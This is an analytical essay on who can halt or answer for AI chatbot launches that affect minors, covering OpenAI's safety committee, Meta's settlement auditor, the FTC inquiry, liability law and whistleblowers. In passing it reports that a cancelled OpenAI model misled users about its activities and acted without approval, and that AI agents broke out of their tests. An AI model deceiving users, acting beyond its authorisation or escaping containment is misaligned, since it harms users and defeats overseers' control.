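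## Who can stop a launch and who answers for it

Testing protects people only if someone can act on a bad result. OpenAI has a board committee that can halt a release, and its chair has testified that the committee formally asked for a delay twice, but nothing public suggests that either delay concerned minors. Meta agreed in August 2026 to let an independent auditor examine how it protects teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, though its list of the agreed terms does not mention chatbots. Laws more often hold a named person responsible for compliance or paperwork than for the decision to launch.

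### Four roles in a launch decision

Someone reads the test results and recommends for or against a launch, someone decides, and another body may be able to veto that decision. If the product then hurts a child, someone has to answer for it. The founder of a start-up may make both the recommendation and the decision, with no one able to veto it, while a large company usually divides these roles among different people.

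| Role | OpenAI's models | Meta's AI characters in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends | The Safety Advisory Group, on catastrophic risks | Child-safety staff |
| Decides | The company's leaders | Mark Zuckerberg, according to employees' messages |
| Can veto | The Safety and Security Committee | Nobody, as far as the public record shows |
| Pays for harm | OpenAI, if it loses in court; the Raine family has also sued Sam Altman | Meta |

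The people who recommend whether to launch usually know the most about the risk and have the least power. When Meta's staff lost the argument over parental controls, they apparently had nobody else to appeal to. The person who decides has to weigh safety against revenue, competitors and the users who would benefit, so a veto is most useful when held by people who do not have to make that trade-off. Payment for harm often comes years later, when the executives who approved the launch may have left.

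### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee independent of management in September 2024, and Sam Altman stepped down from it. The Decoder listed four members at the time: Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. Kolter is the chair.

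The clearest public statement of its powers comes from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated mission as well as profit, under the control of the original nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had spent months reviewing the plan. In September they told the company they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers, according to AP News' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* (2025). They let the restructuring go ahead on conditions, which the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out:

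- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and the company must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over actions that concern safety and security.
- It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company but may attend all the company's board meetings.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.

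Delaware's conditions also require that within a year at least two directors, including the committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. The state must receive advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

For minors, the most valuable condition is the power to halt a release even when OpenAI's thresholds would allow it, because those thresholds cover only catastrophic risks. The memorandum's only clause about teenagers is much weaker. It commits OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", which almost any measure would satisfy.

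It is also unclear which launches the committee reviews. The memorandum refers to "model development and deployment", which might not cover a new persona, longer memory or an adult mode for an existing model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, says OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" matter. Kolter has said the committee's concerns include mental health, so it could probably review these product changes if it chose to.

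In November 2025 Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the committee could request delays until the company had taken certain precautions, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so. According to Not For Private Gain, he later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee can delay launches in practice, but Kolter's published testimony does not identify the models or the reasons. OpenAI could publish the number of delays each year and the kind of risk behind them without revealing the committee's discussions.

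In August 2026, OpenAI also slowed development of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, required it to have safeguards in place first (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In September it cancelled the launch of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, telling CTV News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ha, *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model sometimes misled users about its activities or acted without approval (Kitson, *OpenAI cancels launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after critical security issues*, 2026).

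The cancellation is consistent with OpenAI's promise, after its sycophantic 2025 update, to block launches over problems such as deception. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the committee, the Safety Advisory Group or Altman made the decision. In the August case, a written threshold helped because staff could point to a rule instead of persuading managers that the risk was serious enough. OpenAI has not published a threshold for minors, such as a failure rate on self-harm above which it will not release a model.

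Even the Safety Advisory Group's role has little legal protection. SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most powerful AI models, allows penalties for developers that break their own published safety frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a separate framework to comply with that law. According to Not For Private Gain, the group's responsibility for judging whether safeguards are sufficient appears only in OpenAI's older, voluntary framework.

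The committee may also be too close to the company and too small. Apart from Kolter, every director of the nonprofit also sat on the company's board in September 2026, so his colleagues on the committee could veto launches by a company they helped to run. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and had not yet done so. The committee's four members work part-time, and there was no public evidence that they had their own staff. They can judge a summary of test results but would struggle to notice if the company had tested the wrong thing.

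### The auditor in Meta's settlement

On 26 August 2026 Meta settled claims by 52 attorneys general over harm to teenagers on Facebook and Instagram. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, with about $12 billion guaranteed, and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion (AEI, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026).

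Meta and a committee of up to six state attorney general offices must agree on an independent auditor. The auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents, and can take concerns directly to the states. If it finds a material weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it. The auditor's other recommendations are not binding, and the states apparently have to keep its reports confidential.

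This access is the settlement's main strength. An auditor who can interview staff and read their messages could find a warning that managers had overruled, years before a lawsuit forced the company to disclose it. But the auditor cannot veto launches, and because the reports are confidential, a parent could not find out that Meta had rejected a protection the auditor recommended.

Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists protections for users under 18 on Instagram and Facebook, such as a two-hour daily limit and a block on most features between midnight and 6 a.m. None of the published terms directly regulates AI characters or the Meta AI assistant. The auditor evaluates whether Meta keeps to the agreement, so it would probably have no duty to test what a chatbot says to a 14-year-old.

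The settlement could still help indirectly. Within a year, Meta must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults to a required level of accuracy, which would also help it keep teenagers away from AI characters. The time limits may help less because they exempt direct messages. If Meta treats a chatbot conversation as a direct message, a teenager could continue it after midnight.

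### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they develop and approve characters for companion chatbots, how they test for harm before and after release, and what they do to limit harm to children. It also asked how they make money from engagement and enforce their age limits. The FTC was using its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

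Full answers to the FTC would fill many gaps in the public history of these products, including what Character Technologies tested before it admitted 13-year-olds. But the FTC does not appear to have published a report or announced any case based on the answers. The agency ordered a similar study of social media and video services in December 2020 and published it in September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot report would appear in mid-2029 and describe products that companies had already replaced.

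### Legal ways to make a person responsible

| Legal method | Who answers | For what | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation under Adam's Law | An officer of the operator | The accuracy of the audit summary sent to the Attorney General | The officer need not have approved the launch |
| Ofcom's codes on children's safety | A named person who reports to the company's top governing body | Compliance with the duties to protect children | The person may have no power to refuse a launch |
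| A lawsuit against an executive | Usually the chief executive or a founder | That person's own part in the harm | Plaintiffs have to prove personal involvement |
| Directors' duties in Delaware | Board members | A good-faith effort to oversee serious risks | Any damages normally go to the company |

Adam's Law goes furthest towards checking whether a responsible person has real power, because auditors must examine how the operator designates and empowers senior staff. An auditor could ask whether the head of child safety has ever delayed a release, and who can dismiss her. But many launches will happen before any audit, and the officer's attestation covers only the audit summary, so an officer could attest truthfully even if the product is dangerous.

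The British system adds a threat of prosecution, but mainly for obstructing the regulator. When Ofcom requests information, it can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for the answers. That manager commits a crime if the company fails to comply and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent this. Executives can also be prosecuted if they consent to the company disobeying certain Ofcom orders on child safety, or if it disobeys them through their neglect. An executive who approves a badly tested chatbot therefore faces little personal risk until Ofcom has investigated and issued an order.

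American plaintiffs have sued company leaders personally. The Raine family sued Altman, and Kentucky sued both founders of Character.AI. These claims are hard to win because running a company does not make someone liable for everything it does. In November 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims against Zuckerberg personally in the large group of social media cases, finding that the plaintiffs had not shown enough specific involvement on his part. Such involvement is even harder to prove when managers make decisions in conversation and leave no written record. Even if plaintiffs win, an executive may personally pay little, because companies commonly cover their executives' legal costs and buy insurance for them.

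Directors' duties could matter more than they have so far. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. Delaware's highest court let the case continue because the shareholder alleged that the board had no committee or regular procedure for overseeing food safety. A Delaware company whose main product is an AI companion for teenagers would be wise to have a board procedure for child safety. In 2023 a lower Delaware court held that officers also owe a duty of oversight, which could cover a head of safety who ignored repeated warnings.

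But plaintiffs must prove bad faith, and a board that receives regular reports can usually defend itself even if it responds to them poorly. An injured child's family gets nothing from such a case unless it owns shares. The attorneys general's conditions add a stricter rule for OpenAI, whose directors may not defend an unsafe launch by citing its expected profit.

### Staff who object

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). He also argued that releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic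 failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra that week, which is some evidence against the claim that it always puts the launch first.

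Robinson's main example was OpenAI's failure to stop AI agents from breaking out of their tests, so his essay is weak evidence about ChatGPT for Teens. His criticism of trial and error still applies to products for minors, because children suffer from the errors. He knew more than most critics about what the safety reports contained. But an author of such reports can describe a risk without being able to stop the launch, and in the end he could only resign.

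In another dispute, which concerned minors more directly, a top safety executive at OpenAI opposed the release of erotica on ChatGPT, and the company fired her before it shelved the plan. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". The public evidence does not establish which account is right. Even so, colleagues who saw an objector lose her job might hesitate to object.

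California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, whether they tell a regulator or a manager with authority to investigate. From July 2027, when Adam's Law begins to require risk assessments, this protection would cover an employee who reports a missing assessment. An employee who considers a lawful launch reckless has much less protection. For example, a complaint that romantic characters are bad for 14-year-olds may not identify any broken law.

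SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. But it defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Harm to 60 teenagers in 60 separate chatbot conversations would probably not qualify. British law is better suited to such cases because it protects a worker who reasonably believes that the health or safety of "any individual" is in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest. California could adopt the same wording for staff working on products that minors use.

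### Whether one named person improves decisions

The case for a single named approver is that people read a document more carefully when they have to sign it. Snap said it had overlooked a wrong risk rating for teenagers in four versions of its assessment. An executive who had to sign under the words "high" and "accepted" would have had a strong reason to ask what they meant.

Meta's case shows that release governance needs more than a powerful decision-maker. Everyone at Meta knew that Zuckerberg had the final say in 2024, but the evidence of what he decided on parental controls is second-hand. A signed record with the staff's objections attached would have shown what he decided. If he did refuse the controls, having to write down a reason might have changed his mind.

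Naming a person can also produce a scapegoat. A company could name the author of its safety report, who has no power to delay a launch, and dismiss that person when something goes wrong. The named person should therefore be whoever decides whether to launch. Robinson's comparison with nuclear power also applies here, because nuclear plants have layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. A company that relied on one careful executive would have no such protection. A named approver works best alongside an independent body that can also block a launch.

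The opposite danger is that the approver refuses too many launches. Suppose a chatbot would bring its users $20 million in benefits if all went well, but cause $100 million in harm if it had a serious fault. Launching it would be worthwhile if the chance of a fault were below about 17%. Suppose also that the approver would earn a $50,000 bonus for a successful launch and lose $2 million in pay and future earnings after a harmful one. An approver who considered only their own earnings would refuse any launch with a risk of serious fault above 2.4%, and so would keep many worthwhile products from teenagers.

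But this assumes that the approver is penalized for every harmful launch. If only one in ten led to a penalty, and the approver kept the bonus for the other nine, the same person would accept a risk of up to 24%. Since many harmful replies go unreported, carelessness may be the more likely error. Raising the penalty would correct it only if someone could estimate how many harmful launches go undetected.

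A better approach is to judge approvers on how they made the decision. An approver who skipped the tests or hid a warning would face a penalty even if no child came to harm, while one who read good evidence and accepted a small, documented risk would not. British banking rules work roughly this way. Since 2016, regulators have been able to penalise a senior manager for a breach in his or her area if the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In a 2020 survey by the banking regulator, about 95% of firms said the rules had improved individuals' behaviour, though firms have an incentive to give their regulator a favourable answer.

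The main risk of judging approvers by their process is that they will collect paperwork to protect themselves. An outside test of the finished product can partly expose this, because it can reveal a high failure rate however complete the paperwork is. Approvers will also have less reason to refuse too often if they have options besides yes and no. An executive who would not risk opening a chatbot to every teenager might approve it for 3,000 older teenagers, with a stopping rule and a set date to review the decision.
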